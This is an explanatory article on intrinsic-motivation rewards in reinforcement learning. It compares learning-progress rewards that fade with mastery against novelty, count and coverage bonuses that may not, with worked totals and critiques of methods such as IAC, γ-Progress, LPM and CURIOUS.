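# Curiosity that fades with mastery and curiosity that does not: learning-progress and novelty rewards compared

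## Background: rewarding an agent for exploring

In artificial intelligence and robotics, intrinsic motivation is a family of methods that reward a learning system for exploring, whether or not the exploring helps with any task. The term comes from psychology, where it covers play, puzzles and whatever else people and animals do for its own sake. An engineer can base the reward on learning progress, which is the recent improvement in the system's predictions or skills. This reward falls to zero once there is nothing left to improve. An engineer can instead reward novelty, giving the system a bonus for reaching states it has rarely or never visited. A related method, the coverage reward, favours spreading visits widely over the possible states. Whether novelty and coverage rewards run out depends on how the engineer defines them.

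### Reinforcement learning in brief

All of these rewards are used in reinforcement learning, which is learning by trial and error from a numerical score. *Intrinsic Motivation and Reinforcement Learning* (Barto, 2012) describes the standard setup. At each time step, the agent (the learning program) receives a description of its situation, called the state, and outputs an action. The action affects the next state, and a component that Barto calls the critic returns a number, the reward. In a video game, the state might be the picture on the screen, the action a push of the joystick, and the reward the change in score. The policy is the rule that links states to actions, and training adjusts it. Many tasks are divided into episodes, such as one game from the opening screen to "game over".

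Training aims at the return, which is the sum of future rewards, usually with later rewards counting for less:

$$G_t = r_{t+1} + \gamma r_{t+2} + \gamma^2 r_{t+3} + \dots$$

The discount factor $\gamma$ lies between 0 and 1. At $\gamma = 0.99$, a reward 100 steps away counts for about 37% of its full value, and one 300 steps away for about 5%. Because the return is a sum, an exploration reward that falls to zero adds nothing to it and does not penalise the agent for carrying on. Any remaining rewards then determine which behaviour training favours.

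Barto's diagram puts the critic in the agent's environment, where "environment" means everything outside the component that learns from reward, including other parts of the same robot or program. He warns against taking the diagram to mean that every reward must come from the outside world. A score computed from the agent's own prediction errors fits the theory as well as points in a game do, and the learning algorithm is the same for both.

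### Why researchers added a second reward

Trial and error works when random actions earn a reward fairly often. When they don't, every policy scores zero and training has no basis for selecting one over another. Montezuma's Revenge, an Atari game in which the player crosses rooms full of deadly obstacles to collect keys and open doors, is a well-known hard case. Burda, Edwards and colleagues note in *Exploration by Random Network Distillation* (2018) that its rewards are hundreds of steps apart even under the best play. Ordinary algorithms often fail to find a single positive reward in games of this type.

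*Computational Theories of Curiosity-Driven Learning* (Oudeyer, 2018) describes an experiment by Forestier and colleagues in which a humanoid robot sits in front of a joystick that steers a toy crane. The crane can push a ball that the robot cannot reach. If an engineer rewarded the robot in proportion to the ball's speed, the reward would stay at zero for a prohibitively long time, because most random sequences of motor commands never touch the joystick, let alone move the crane in the right way. Forestier and colleagues instead had the robot generate its own practice goals and choose among them by learning progress. While practising hand movements, the robot knocked the joystick. It then practised with the joystick, which moved the crane, and within a few hours it could move the ball.

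(A denser outside reward is no sure cure. Oudeyer imagines a baby trying to reach a box of sweets on top of the kitchen furniture. If the baby simply minimises its distance to the sweets, it crawls to the foot of the furniture and stretches out an arm, which gets it no closer to learning to climb a chair.)

The usual remedy adds a second term to the reward:

$$r = r_e + \beta r_i$$

Here $r_e$ is the extrinsic reward, which the agent gets for succeeding at the task. The training system computes the intrinsic reward $r_i$ from the agent's own learning or experience. The weight $\beta$ sets how much the intrinsic reward counts relative to the extrinsic one. At zero, the agent trains on the task alone, and at a large enough value, the task hardly counts.

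Burda and colleagues write the sum without a $\beta$, which is equivalent to setting it to 1. They also divide the intrinsic reward by a running estimate of the standard deviation of the intrinsic returns, to keep it on a consistent scale. If the raw bonus shrinks during training and the estimate shrinks with it, the division offsets part of the fading.

Burda and colleagues also had to decide whether the intrinsic return should end with each episode. If it ends at "game over", the agent is discouraged from risking a jump towards an unseen room, because failure cuts off all future novelty. They let the intrinsic return continue into later games, and agents with no outside reward explored more rooms that way.

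Those agents found more than half of the rooms in Montezuma's Revenge when trained only on the exploration bonus. When trained on both rewards, the best agent often found 22 of the 24 rooms on the first level. Burda's *Large-Scale Study of Curiosity-Driven Learning* reports surprisingly good performance from agents trained without outside rewards across 54 standard environments. It also found that in many games the curiosity objective aligned closely with the designers' built-in rewards. That is some reason for caution, because a game that rewards players for reaching new places is an easy test for a bonus that does the same.

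### From drives to novelty and competence

Psychologists came to study exploration through their work on needs such as hunger. Clark Hull's drive theory, developed in the 1940s and early 1950s, traced all behaviour to bodily needs, or to things an animal had learned to associate with them. Such a drive ends when the need is met, as hunger does when the animal eats.

Exploration did not fit the theory well. Barto recounts that hungry rats would sometimes explore an unfamiliar space rather than eat, and that rats would cross electrified grids to reach new places. Harlow's rhesus monkeys worked for hours on a mechanical puzzle with no food or water in return. Some theorists responded by adding an exploration drive or a manipulation drive to the list. Robert White objected in 1959 that these were hardly drives at all, because they do not come from a bodily deficit and they tend to decrease gradually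 rather than end with a climax like a meal. He preferred to group them under competence, by which he meant effective interaction with the environment.

Daniel Berlyne focused on what makes a situation interesting. He named novelty, surprise and complexity among other properties, and held that a moderate amount is the most rewarding. Dember, Earl and Paradise had published a related experiment in 1957. They put rats in a figure-eight runway. One loop had horizontal stripes on its walls, which give a moving rat a nearly constant view, and the other had vertical stripes, which give it a changing one. Rats that at first preferred the horizontal stripes later spent most of their time with the vertical ones, while rats that started with the vertical stripes rarely switched. Dember and Earl proposed that experience makes a stimulus simpler to the animal, so the level of complexity it prefers keeps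 rising. This is close to a learning-progress account, but the experiment could not show what a rat does once it is used to the most complex thing available.

### The noisy TV, and the move to rewarding improvement

Jürgen Schmidhuber's first scheme for turning curiosity into a reward for a machine used a world model, a network that learns to predict the next input from the current input and action. The scheme rewarded the controller whenever the model's prediction was wrong, because a wrong prediction marks something still to learn. As the model improves, the error and the reward both fall, and training shifts the controller towards situations that the model still predicts badly. Even a reward for error therefore fades in a world that the model can learn completely.

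Schmidhuber (1991) explained in *Curious Model-Building Control Systems* that rewarding an agent for prediction error causes trouble when the world contains randomness. Such an agent can keep returning to a source of unlearnable randomness, which researchers now call a noisy TV. For example, a television might have a single pixel that is black (0) or white (1) with equal chance at every step. The best prediction is 0.5, so the squared error stays at 0.25, while the error in the learnable parts of the world shrinks towards zero. An agent rewarded for prediction error therefore ends up in front of the television.

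Prediction error combines two kinds of uncertainty that a designer would want to separate. Epistemic uncertainty comes from a shortage of data, and more experience removes it. Aleatoric uncertainty comes from randomness in the process itself, so it remains however much data the agent collects. Burda and colleagues list two further sources of error. The model may lack the information or capacity that the problem requires, or training may fail to find the best predictor the model can represent.

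An outcome that follows fixed rules can still look random to a learner that cannot predict it. *Intrinsic Motivation Systems for Autonomous Mental Development* (Oudeyer, Kaplan and Hafner, 2007) describes a robot that maximises prediction error and gets stuck running into a wall because it cannot predict the bounce. The bounce obeys ordinary mechanics, but to predict it the robot would need perfect knowledge of its own body and the wall. In practice, whether prediction error is irreducible depends on the learner's sensors and model.

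Schmidhuber's solution was to reward improvement. In his 1991 design, the intrinsic reward is the change in the estimated reliability of the model's predictions, and the system adds it to any outside reward. Once the prediction for the pixel has settled at 0.5, the error stays at 0.25, so the change and the reward are both zero. A fully predictable room also yields zero, because its error can't fall any further. The reward is positive only while the model is getting better, so it is zero both when the model has mastered something and when it has no hope of learning it, and nobody can tell which from the reward alone.

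Schmidhuber tested a reward for model improvement in an artificial world of 100 states whose reactions were partly random and partly deterministic. The model's error on the deterministic reactions fell up to 10 times faster than it did with random search. Schmidhuber attributed this to the system's focus on states where the model could still improve, which is plausible. But he compared the system only with random search, so the result doesn't separate the benefit of rewarding improvement from the benefit of directed exploration in general.

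In *Motivated Cognition*, Gottlieb, Lopes and Oudeyer (2017) argue that many of the tasks an agent could take up in a natural environment are impossible to master, and that an agent whose curiosity values all information alike will waste most of its time. Burda and colleagues agree, but object that measuring improvement, as learning-progress methods do, tends to take a lot of computation and is hard to scale up. Their own bonus still uses prediction error, but on a task with no randomness in it, copying the output of a fixed, randomly initialised network.

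Oudeyer and Kaplan (2007), in *What is intrinsic motivation?*, set out to sort the growing stock of such schemes. The version of their typology in *How can we define intrinsic motivation?* has two main classes. Knowledge-based motives compare what the agent predicted with what happened. Competence-based motives compare a goal that the agent set for itself with what it achieved. The two can diverge, since an agent may predict perfectly well that a ball will roll off the table and still be unable to catch it. (A third, "morphological" class scores patterns among the sensor readings of the moment and involves no learning.)

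Both classes include rewards that fade and rewards that do not, so calling a reward "intrinsic" does not tell us whether it fades. A knowledge-based reward may track the size of the error or its decline. A competence-based reward may favour the goals at which the agent fails worst, or it may track competence progress, which is learning progress measured by success at goals. The typology also includes a reward for familiarity, which grows as predictions improve.

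### The reward in training and the policy that results

A reward shapes behaviour through training, when the algorithm uses it to adjust the parameters of the policy, which chooses the agent's actions. In most deployments, engineers stop updating those parameters, and the frozen policy keeps mapping states to actions whether or not anything still computes a reward. Suppose a policy has learned to open every door because doing so earned a bonus. If the bonus would have reached zero only after the freeze, the policy still opens doors. If the bonus reaches zero earlier, further training may weaken the habit, but a zero reward does not itself discourage opening doors.

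Behaviour can fade while training continues. Burda and colleagues trained agents on the exploration bonus alone. These agents got their best game scores when they interacted with certain objects, but they had no incentive to keep doing so once the interactions became repetitive, and their scores were not consistently high. The bonus is non-stationary, so the same event earns different amounts at different points in training, and the policy was still changing in response. Once a policy is frozen, changes in the bonus no longer affect it.

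Animals can respond directly when a reward becomes less valuable to them. Barto describes a 1971 experiment in which Mollenauer trained hungry rats to run down an alley for food, then tested them when they were no longer hungry. They ran slower at once, before they could learn that food was now worth less to them. Barto fits this into reinforcement learning by counting the animal's internal condition as part of the state. An artificial policy could respond the same way if its input or memory indicated what the agent had already mastered. A policy whose only input is the current screen lacks this information.

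A reward that fades with mastery raises three questions. Does it limit acquisitive pressure, the incentive to keep gaining territory, resources, skills or access because more is always useful? How much exploration is lost on problems where a longer-lasting bonus would have kept the agent searching? And does the trained policy's behaviour still show this fading once the reward is gone?

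## What it means for a reward to be satiable

Sorting exploration rewards by name gives a quick answer: learning progress fades and novelty does not. That is too simple, because a reward can run out in one sense and keep paying in another. Five properties need separating:

- *Local satiation*: the reward from one particular skill, state or prediction falls to zero.
- *Global satiation*: the reward from everything the agent can reach falls to zero.
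- *A bounded lifetime total*: however long the agent runs, its rewards never add up to more than some fixed number.
- *Resetting*: the reward returns to its starting level at the beginning of every episode.
- *Recovery after disuse*: the reward for a skill or state grows back while the agent leaves it alone.

Global satiation and the total reward an agent collects over its lifetime depend on the environment as well as the reward formula. A learning-progress reward that runs out within an hour in an empty room might last for years in a library.

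### Adding up the rewards

Signed learning progress on a single item has a simple total. Bhaskara and Wang (2026), in *Curiosity-Critic*, write Schmidhuber's improvement reward as the model's error on a transition before one training step, minus its error on the same transition afterwards. (A transition is a state, the agent's action there and the state that follows.) Let $e_n$ be the error on one item after $n$ visits. The $n$th visit pays $e_{n-1} - e_n$, and $N$ visits pay

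$$\sum_{n=1}^{N}(e_{n-1}-e_n) = (e_0-e_1)+(e_1-e_2)+\dots+(e_{N-1}-e_N) = e_0-e_N$$

In this telescoping sum, each intermediate error is added once and subtracted once, so only the first and last remain. Errors cannot go below zero, so the agent never earns more than $e_0$ in total from that item, however many times it visits. This result assumes that the agent loses as much reward when its prediction worsens as it gains from an equal improvement, and that the error does not change between visits. If the model forgets the item while training on others, the agent can earn reward for the same improvement again.

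Other formulas that reward improvement have quite different totals. *Beyond Noisy-TVs* (2025) shows that the reward in a method called Learning Progress Monitoring is zero if and only if the model has learned nothing new, which is local satiation. But the reward in this analysis is the fall in the *logarithm* of the error. These falls add up to $\log(e_0/e_N)$, which grows without limit as $e_N$ approaches zero. Cutting the error from 0.5 to 0.25 earns the same reward as cutting it from 0.0002 to 0.0001. Irreducible noise would keep the error above some minimum and so limit the total, but in a perfectly predictable world the total has no limit as long as the model keeps improving.

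Bhaskara and Wang's own reward can also exceed the telescoping limit. They start from the improvement in the model's predictions over the agent's whole history, and simplify it to the current error minus the error that will remain once the model has converged. A transition that the agent has visited ten times appears ten times in that history, so improvement on it counts ten times. If the error on a fully predictable item starts at 1 and halves with each visit, the rewards are 1, 1/2, 1/4 and so on, which total 2, whereas one-step progress would total 1. If the error falls more slowly, so that the reward for the $n$th visit is $1/n$, the total grows without limit, though very slowly, reaching about 5.2 after 100 visits and 9.8 after 10,000.

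Novelty bonuses often fade as well. Lintunen, Ady and colleagues (2025), in *Towards a Formal Theory of the Need for Competence*, give the formula for an algorithm called RIDE, which measures how much the agent's action changed its surroundings and divides by the square root of the number of visits to the resulting state. With the size of the change held at 1, the $n$th visit pays $1/\sqrt{n}$. That is 1 on the first visit, 0.1 on the hundredth and 0.01 on the ten-thousandth. The area under the curve $1/\sqrt{x}$ gives a good estimate of the total:

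$$\sum_{n=1}^{N}\frac{1}{\sqrt{n}} \approx \int_0^N \frac{dx}{\sqrt{x}} = 2\sqrt{N}$$

(The estimate is about 1.5 too high when $N$ is large.) Four times as many visits yield about twice the total bonus. In a fixed, finite world, the bonus at every state approaches zero while the total grows without bound, so global satiation in the limit does not imply a bounded lifetime total.

All of this assumes that $n$ counts visits over the agent's whole life. If the count restarts with each episode, so does the bonus. *Found by Search, Broken by a Shortcut* (Metoyer, 2026), which uses agents that solve small grid-world puzzles, defines a new view as one that the agent has not yet seen in the current episode. A bonus for new views would reward each view only once per episode, but the agent could receive it again for the same view in the next episode. If each episode offers $K$ new views, the agent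 can collect up to $KM$ bonuses over $M$ episodes.

Coverage rewards raise a different difficulty. If $p_i$ is the share of recent visits that went to state $i$, the entropy of those visits is

$$H = -\sum_i p_i \log p_i$$

The entropy of the agent's recent visits is zero when it stays in one state and highest, at $\log K$, when it visits all $K$ states equally often. For 100 states, the maximum is about 4.6. The agent has to keep moving among the states to stay at this maximum, because staying in one concentrates its recent visits there and lowers the entropy.

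If the designer rewards the *change* in entropy, the total cannot exceed $\log K$, because the sum again telescopes. Rewarding the *level* instead gives 4.6 on every step for as long as the tour continues, so the total has no fixed bound. This choice can affect the lifetime total more than whether the quantity measures knowledge or novelty.

### A world of 100 states

Suppose a world has 100 states, and the model starts with an error of 1 on each. In each episode, the agent takes 100 steps and visits every state once. After 10,000 steps it has visited each state 100 times, and after a million steps, 10,000 times.

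| Reward | Total after 10,000 steps | Total after 1,000,000 steps |
|---|---|---|
| Signed progress | at most 100 | at most 100 |
| Count bonus, $1/\sqrt{n}$ | about 2,000 | about 20,000 |
| Episodic novelty | 10,000 | 1,000,000 |
| Entropy, paying the level | about 46,000 | about 4,600,000 |

The count-bonus figures come from $2\sqrt{N}$ for each state, which is $100 \times 20$ and then $100 \times 200$. (Adding the terms one by one gives 1,859 and 19,854.)

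Differences along a row matter more than differences down a column, which mean little because the designer can scale any of these rewards through the weight $\beta$. A hundredfold increase in experience leaves the ceiling on progress unchanged, but multiplies the count bonus by 10 and the other two by 100. By this measure, a lifetime count bonus is as far from episodic novelty as from learning progress.

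Lifetime totals can mislead, though, because training aims to maximize the discounted return, which excludes past rewards. With $\gamma = 0.99$, a reward of 1 on every step forever gives a return of $1/(1-\gamma) = 100$. Episodic novelty still gives that return after a million steps, provided the designer lets the intrinsic return continue past the end of each episode. By then the count bonus has shrunk to 0.01 per step, which gives a return of about 1, and progress on mastered items gives a return of zero. A task reward of 0.1 per step would then outweigh the count bonus, even though the bonus's lifetime total is unbounded.

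### When new items keep arriving

The ceiling of 100 on progress depends on there being only 100 items. If one new learnable item instead arrives every 100 steps, again with an error of 1, the agent has met 10,100 items by a million steps. Its progress rewards can then total up to 10,100, and this limit grows linearly with time. An agent that spreads its visits evenly has visited each item only about 99 times, so its count bonuses total roughly 190,000 instead of 20,000. Episodic novelty gives at most 1 per step in both cases. The ceiling on entropy rises from 4.6 to 9.2.

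None of these designs is globally satiated in a world that keeps supplying new material. For learning progress, this holds only if the material is learnable and the agent can find it, in which case mastery only pauses the reward. Global satiation also covers only what the agent can currently reach. An agent with nothing left to learn indoors may still have a reason to open the door, because doing so can give it new material to learn.

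Old items can change too. Ady (2023), in *Specific Machine Curiosity*, points out that decaying bonuses suit changing environments poorly because they do not encourage an agent to return to places it has already visited often enough. A visit count stays high even if the state now behaves differently. Sutton's Dyna-Q+ agent (1990) had one of the earliest exploration bonuses, and it avoided this problem because the bonus for a state grew with the time since the agent's last visit. Sutton added the bonus to the agent's estimate of the state's value rather than to the reward, but it still drew the agent back. Such a bonus recovers after disuse, whether or not the state has changed. While the agent checks one state, the bonuses for all the others grow, so they can never all be zero at once.

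### Good enough, and a set point

Satisficing means accepting an option that is good enough instead of searching for the best one. It describes how an agent chooses, whereas satiation describes how much reward remains. An agent that satisfices could stop pursuing an episodic novelty bonus even if the bonus would never run out. A maximising agent will pursue a progress reward that is almost exhausted if no other reward is available. For example, if its error on some item has fallen to 0.001, it will still try to remove that last thousandth.

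Homeostasis means holding a variable near a set point, as a thermostat holds a temperature. *Boredom-Driven Curious Learning by Homeo-Heterostatic Value Gradients* uses Oudeyer and Kaplan's distinction between homeostatic motivation, which drives a system to cancel out disturbances, and heterostatic motivation, which drives it to disturb its own equilibrium. It links boredom with the homeostatic kind and curiosity with the heterostatic kind. Hunger is homeostatic, but it is a poor model for learning progress because it returns a few hours after a meal, whereas a fully learned prediction needs no more learning unless the model forgets it or the world changes.

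Baldassarre draws a related line, which *Learning autonomy in two or three steps* discusses: extrinsic motivation responds to the homeostatic needs of the body, and intrinsic motivation responds to skills and knowledge. Metoyer's reward cuts across it by giving homeostatic needs to an exploring agent. There are four, for seeing new views, picking objects up, dropping them, and toggling doors or boxes. Each need $h_k$ starts every episode at 0.5. The matching event relieves it, and some needs refill at a steady rate. The reward is the fall in a weighted sum of squares:

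$$V(h) = \sum_k w_k h_k^2, \qquad r_t = V(h_t) - V(h_{t+1})$$

The reward is a change in $V$, so its sum over an episode depends only on the values of $V$ at the start and end. With positive weights, the agent cannot earn more than the starting value of $V$, which is about 0.64 for the main reward that Metoyer tested. Letting needs grow back does not raise this limit, because the agent loses reward as a need grows, before it gains any by relieving it. But each new episode resets every need to 0.5, so a thousand episodes can yield up to 640, and the total over a lifetime has no bound.

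Limiting how much reward an agent can get does not control how it gets that reward. Metoyer retrained agents on one puzzle with an extra action that set every need to zero without penalty, so the agent received the whole remaining drive as reward at once. The agents' average success rate over training fell from 0.829 to 0.136.

### Questions that end when answered

Ady argues in a thesis that machines would benefit from five properties of *specific curiosity*, the desire for one particular piece of information. A curious learner acts to get the answer (directedness). The curiosity ends as soon as the learner gets it (cessation when satisfied), or earlier if something distracts the learner (transience). People deliberately seek out things that will make them curious, such as mystery novels (voluntary exposure), and their questions tend to build on what they already know (coherent long-term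 learning).

Cessation when satisfied is local satiation on a very small scale. In Ady's example, a reader who has just learned how the hero of a story escaped death doesn't reread that page, but reads on to find out about the hero's mysterious rescuer. Ady distinguishes this from "knowledge satiation", in which a learner feels that they completely understand a topic. That is closer to global satiation, at least for that topic.

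A count bonus falls to a tenth of its first value only after 100 visits to a state, whereas cessation removes the motive after a single answer. Ady allows that repeated visits can be useful, for instance to check that an action has a consistent effect, but once the learner is confident of the answer, it has no motive to repeat the observation.

Two of the other properties of curiosity limit what an observer can conclude when it ends. Because curiosity is transient, it can end without the learner having found anything out. For example, a shopper forgets the celebrity magazine at the checkout without having opened it. Voluntary exposure works against global satiation, since a learner who runs out of questions looks for more.

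In *Prototyping three key properties of specific curiosity in computational reinforcement learning*, Ady, Shariff and colleagues (2022) built directedness, cessation and voluntary exposure into one agent. They gave it temporary value estimates alongside its persistent ones, so a motive can disappear while longer-term preferences remain. A fuller account of the work, *Five Properties of Specific Curiosity You Didn't Know Curious Machines Should Have* (2022), reports that the agent also learned to seek out situations that made it curious. An agent's curiosity can therefore be satiated on every question while the agent keeps a lasting preference for places where questions arise.

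### A robot whose interest grows back

Kobelrausch, Miedler and Jantsch (2026), in *tinyDSM*, combine several of these properties in a wheeled robot that weighs 150 grams. It has five movement skills: driving straight, turning on the spot, driving a set distance, turning through a set angle and tracing a square. At each step it picks the available skill with the highest score:

$$\text{score} = \text{novelty} \times \text{progress} \times \text{difficulty}$$

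The score is used only to choose what to practise. The routine that learns a skill has its own reward, called fitness, which ranges from 0 to 1 depending on how well the movement came out.

Novelty starts at 50 for every skill. Using a skill multiplies its novelty by 0.9, and each step without use closes 0.3% of the gap to a ceiling of 100:

$$n \leftarrow \begin{cases} 0.9\,n & \text{if the robot uses the skill} \\ n + 0.003\,(100 - n) & \text{otherwise} \end{cases}$$

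Using a skill ten times in a row lowers its novelty from 50 to about 17, and the skill must then sit idle for about 167 steps to get back to 50. Endless practice of one skill would drive its novelty towards zero, so the novelty term satiates locally. But the other four skills recover while the robot practises that one. If it rotated evenly through all five, the novelty of each would settle at around 10. The term therefore does not satiate globally, even in a world where nothing new appears.

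The factor that the researchers call progress depends on current fitness, not on how fitness changes, so it is not learning progress in the ordinary sense. It rises from 20 to 100 as fitness approaches the mastery threshold of 0.95. The threshold is a satisficing rule, since a skill that reaches it counts as learned and can unlock a harder one. Above the threshold, the printed formula is $1 - 20f$, where $f$ is fitness, which would make the score of every mastered skill negative. The researchers probably meant $20(1-f)$, which gives 1 at the threshold and 0 at perfect fitness. They report that raising the constant from 20 to 35 kept mastered skills highly attractive, and only the corrected formula would have that effect.

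On that reading, crossing the threshold cuts a skill's score about a hundredfold, and the regrowing novelty multiplies the remaining score. A skill the robot performed perfectly would score zero however long the robot neglected it. In practice, the motor's gearbox stalls unpredictably and the movements still vary after mastery, so the score usually stays above zero.

In the experiments, the interest scores of the two simplest skills fell as the robot practised them, then slowly rose again while it worked on harder ones. The robot spent most of the later part of the run tracing squares and occasionally went back to the basic skills.

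In another run, the researchers loaded the robot with an extra 380 grams after about six and a half minutes. The same motor commands then produced the wrong distances and angles, fitness on those two skills dropped, and the robot relearned them over about nine minutes. The loss of competence triggered this relearning, whereas the novelty term would send the robot back to a skill that was still intact. Lintunen and colleagues describe a similar response in CURIOUS, an agent that learns to move cubes with a robotic arm. It chooses what to practise by the absolute size of its progress, so it also practises skills that are getting worse.

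Making interest recover faster did not make practice more balanced. When Kobelrausch and colleagues simulated six settings of the rule, the one with the fastest recovery (1% of the gap per step) scored worst and left some skills unused for long periods. They attribute this to an excessive pull towards novelty, at the expense of skills the robot had already learned.

Low scores would not make the robot stop, either. It always practises whichever available skill scores highest, so dividing every score by a million would not change its behaviour. For the robot to stop, a designer would have to add an option to do nothing and give that option a score.

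## How learning-progress rewards work and when they stop

An agent cannot observe its learning progress directly. The designer must estimate how fast the agent is improving from its record of errors, or of successes and failures. Every such estimate compares current performance with earlier performance. How the two are compared determines how soon the reward reaches zero after mastery, and whether it stays there.

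### Regions with their own error records

The simplest measure of learning progress subtracts a robot's average prediction error over the last few minutes from its average over the few minutes before. Oudeyer and colleagues point out that this measure fails once the robot can do more than one thing. Suppose its predictions have an average error of 0.8 when it grips a toy and 0.1 when it turns its head. Switching from gripping to head-turning cuts the error by 0.7, although the robot has learned nothing. A robot rewarded in this way tends to switch suddenly between activities.

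Their method, Intelligent Adaptive Curiosity, compares errors only within one kind of situation, and the robot works out the kinds for itself:

1. The robot stores each experience, meaning its sensor readings, its action and what followed. At first, all experiences belong to a single region.
2. When a region holds too many experiences, the program splits it in two at some value of one sensor or motor setting. It picks the split that leaves the outcomes within each half as similar as possible.
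3. Each region has its own predictor, which trains only on that region's experiences, and its own list of squared errors.
4. The program smooths each list and measures how fast the error is falling.
5. The robot considers a sample of possible actions, looks up the region each one falls in, and takes the action whose region has improved fastest. Some of the time it acts at random instead.

If $\langle e \rangle_t$ is the average of roughly the last 25 errors on a region's list, the progress there is

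$$L = \langle e \rangle_{t-\tau} - \langle e \rangle_t$$

with $\tau$ typically 15. Here $t$ counts entries on the list, so time that the robot spends in other regions does not affect it.

Oudeyer and colleagues first tried a learning-progress reward on a simulated two-wheeled robot in a room with a toy. The robot set its wheel speeds and the frequency of a sound, then predicted its distance from the toy. One band of frequencies made the toy move at random. Another made it jump to the robot, so the distance was always close to zero. A third made it stand still, so the distance depended on the robot's wheel speeds. The robot tried all the sounds about equally for 250 steps, then concentrated on the ones that made the toy jump to it. When its prediction error for those sounds levelled off near zero, it moved on to the sounds that made the toy stand still. It rarely chose the sounds that made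 the toy move at random.

Random actions were essential to this sequence. At one stage, a single region contained both unlearnable and learnable sounds. Its error was rising, so its progress was negative and the robot avoided it. Occasional random actions added enough experiences to the region for it to split. The error then kept rising to a plateau in one half and began to fall in the other.

Random actions are also the only way the robot can return to a region it has mastered. The region's list does not change while the robot is elsewhere, so an estimate of zero stays at zero. If the toy started behaving differently, the robot would discover this only by chance.

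### Comparing a model with its older self

Many later systems use a single neural network as the world model instead of a separate predictor for each region. A designer can then measure progress by keeping an older copy of the network and comparing it with the current one on the same transition.

*Active World Model Learning with Progress Curiosity* (Kim, Sano and colleagues, 2020) starts from an ideal reward, the fall in the model's error over everything it is supposed to learn. An agent could not compute this at every step, and in an unfamiliar world it would not know what to include. The practical substitute is the model's improvement on the transition the agent has just observed.

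The designer still has to decide how old the copy should be. If it is only a few updates old, slow learning is hard to detect, and the agent may give up on difficult transitions too early. If it is very old, the reward overstates how much the agent can still learn. Keeping a copy from exactly $\delta$ updates ago also requires storing every version in between, which Kim and colleagues consider impractical for deep networks once $\delta$ exceeds 3.

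Their solution, γ-Progress, needs only one old model, which moves slightly towards the new one after every update:

$$\theta_{old} \leftarrow \gamma\,\theta_{old} + (1-\gamma)\,\theta_{new}, \qquad r = \mathcal{L}(\theta_{old}) - \mathcal{L}(\theta_{new})$$

Here $\theta$ stands for a model's parameters and $\mathcal{L}$ for its error on the observed transition. This $\gamma$ is unrelated to the discount factor, and Kim and colleagues set it to 0.9995 in all their experiments.

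At that setting, the agent keeps earning reward for a while for something it already knows. If the new model stops changing, the gap between the two sets of parameters halves about every 1,400 updates, and less than 1% of it remains after 10,000.

The delay also raises the lifetime total reward. Suppose the old model's error is a running average of past errors, with the same weights that its parameters give to past parameters. This is only roughly true of a neural network. Each update then lowers the old model's error by $(1-\gamma)$ times the reward. If the agent visits one item at every update, its rewards telescope to at most $e_0/(1-\gamma)$. This limit is still fixed, but it is 2,000 times the initial error $e_0$, which is the limit for one-step progress.

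Kim and colleagues put their agent in the middle of a virtual room, where it could only turn to look at balls. Some balls stayed still, some moved back and forth, some moved at random, and others followed more complicated rules, such as a game of peekaboo in which the ball hid when the agent stared at it. In the formal description, the agent's state includes its whole history and the current parameters of its model, because the reward depends on both. But the controller that chose where to look received only the last three observations. These do not indicate which balls the model has mastered, so the controller's behaviour changes only as further training adjusts it. That training also reuses stored rewards from earlier steps, some of which may reflect progress that has since ended.

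### Predicting the previous model's error

Learning Progress Monitoring (LPM), the method in *Beyond Noisy-TVs*, replaces the old model with a second network that predicts how large the old model's error would have been. The world model predicts the next observation, and the program takes the logarithm of its mean squared error (MSE). A short queue stores recent log errors, about 100 in most of the experiments, along with the observations and actions that led to them. The second network, called the error model, learns from this queue. The reward is

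$$r = g(o,a) - \log \text{MSE}$$

where $g(o,a)$ is the error model's estimate of the previous world model's log error for observation $o$ and action $a$, and the MSE is that of the current model.

If the previous model's MSE in some situation was 0.2 and the current model's is 0.1, the reward is $\log 0.2 - \log 0.1 \approx 0.69$. With pure noise, the expected and actual log errors match on average, so the average reward is zero. Individual rewards still vary around zero because some random images happen to be closer to the prediction than others.

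An experiment with images of handwritten digits measured the fading directly. A 0 was always followed by the same image again, and a 1 by a random digit from 2 to 9. The LPM reward for both transitions fell to about zero after roughly 150 training steps. In Montezuma's Revenge, the reward shrank as exploration stalled, then rose sharply around 20 million steps, when the agent entered a part of the game it had not seen.

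*Beyond Noisy-TVs* supports the method with a theorem about information gain, which measures how far new data shift the learner's beliefs about the right parameters. Formally, it is the Kullback–Leibler divergence of the posterior $p(\theta \mid D)$, the beliefs after seeing data $D$, from the prior $p(\theta)$, the beliefs before. The theorem makes two assumptions:

- The probability of the data depends on the parameters only through the model's error, in the form $\log p(D \mid \theta) = -c \log \text{MSE}(\theta) + \text{const}$, with $c > 0$.
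- The fitted parameters $\theta_D$ explain the data at least as well as the posterior does on average. The best-fitting parameters always satisfy this.

With the reward defined as $r = \mathbb{E}_{p(\theta)}[\log \text{MSE}(\theta)] - \log \text{MSE}(\theta_D)$, the theorem states that

$$r \ge \frac{1}{c}\,\text{IG}$$

where IG is the information gain, and that $r$ is zero exactly when IG is zero.

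*Beyond Noisy-TVs* describes the reward as a "monotone indicator" of information gain, which would mean that more information gain always brings more reward. However, the proof establishes only a lower bound on the reward. With $c = 1$, for example, an experience with an information gain of 1 could earn a reward of 5, while another with a gain of 2 earns a reward of 3. Both satisfy the bound, even though the less informative experience earns more.

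The bound guarantees that when the reward is close to zero, the information gain is too, so the reward cannot vanish while the model still has much to learn from the data. But a small information gain does not guarantee a small reward, so the bound does not rule out a reward that persists after learning has almost stopped.

The theorem's reward also differs from the program's. The theorem averages over everything the learner might have believed about the parameters, whereas the program averages over recent errors of a single previous model. The theorem's reward is an information gain, so it is never negative, but the program's reward is negative whenever a prediction error is larger than the error model predicted.

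### Competence progress, and using progress to choose what to practise

Competence progress replaces prediction error with success at goals. Colas, Fournier and colleagues (2018) used it in *CURIOUS* to train a simulated robotic arm on four kinds of goal, which they call modules: reaching a point, pushing a cube to a target, picking up a cube and placing it, and stacking one cube on another.

The agent tests itself in about 10% of its episodes. Its competence $C_i$ on module $i$ is the share of its last $l$ tests that succeeded, and its progress $LP_i$ is that share minus the share in the $l$ tests before. The agent then picks each of the $N$ modules with probability

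$$p_i = \frac{\epsilon}{N} + (1-\epsilon)\frac{|LP_i|}{\sum_j |LP_j|}$$

where $\epsilon$ is the fraction of choices made at random. Suppose $\epsilon$ is 0.2 and the four modules have progress of 0.3, −0.1, 0 and 0. The agent picks them with probabilities 0.65, 0.25, 0.05 and 0.05. The second module gets a quarter of the practice because its success rate is falling. Under Intelligent Adaptive Curiosity, the same decline would count as negative progress and drive the robot away.

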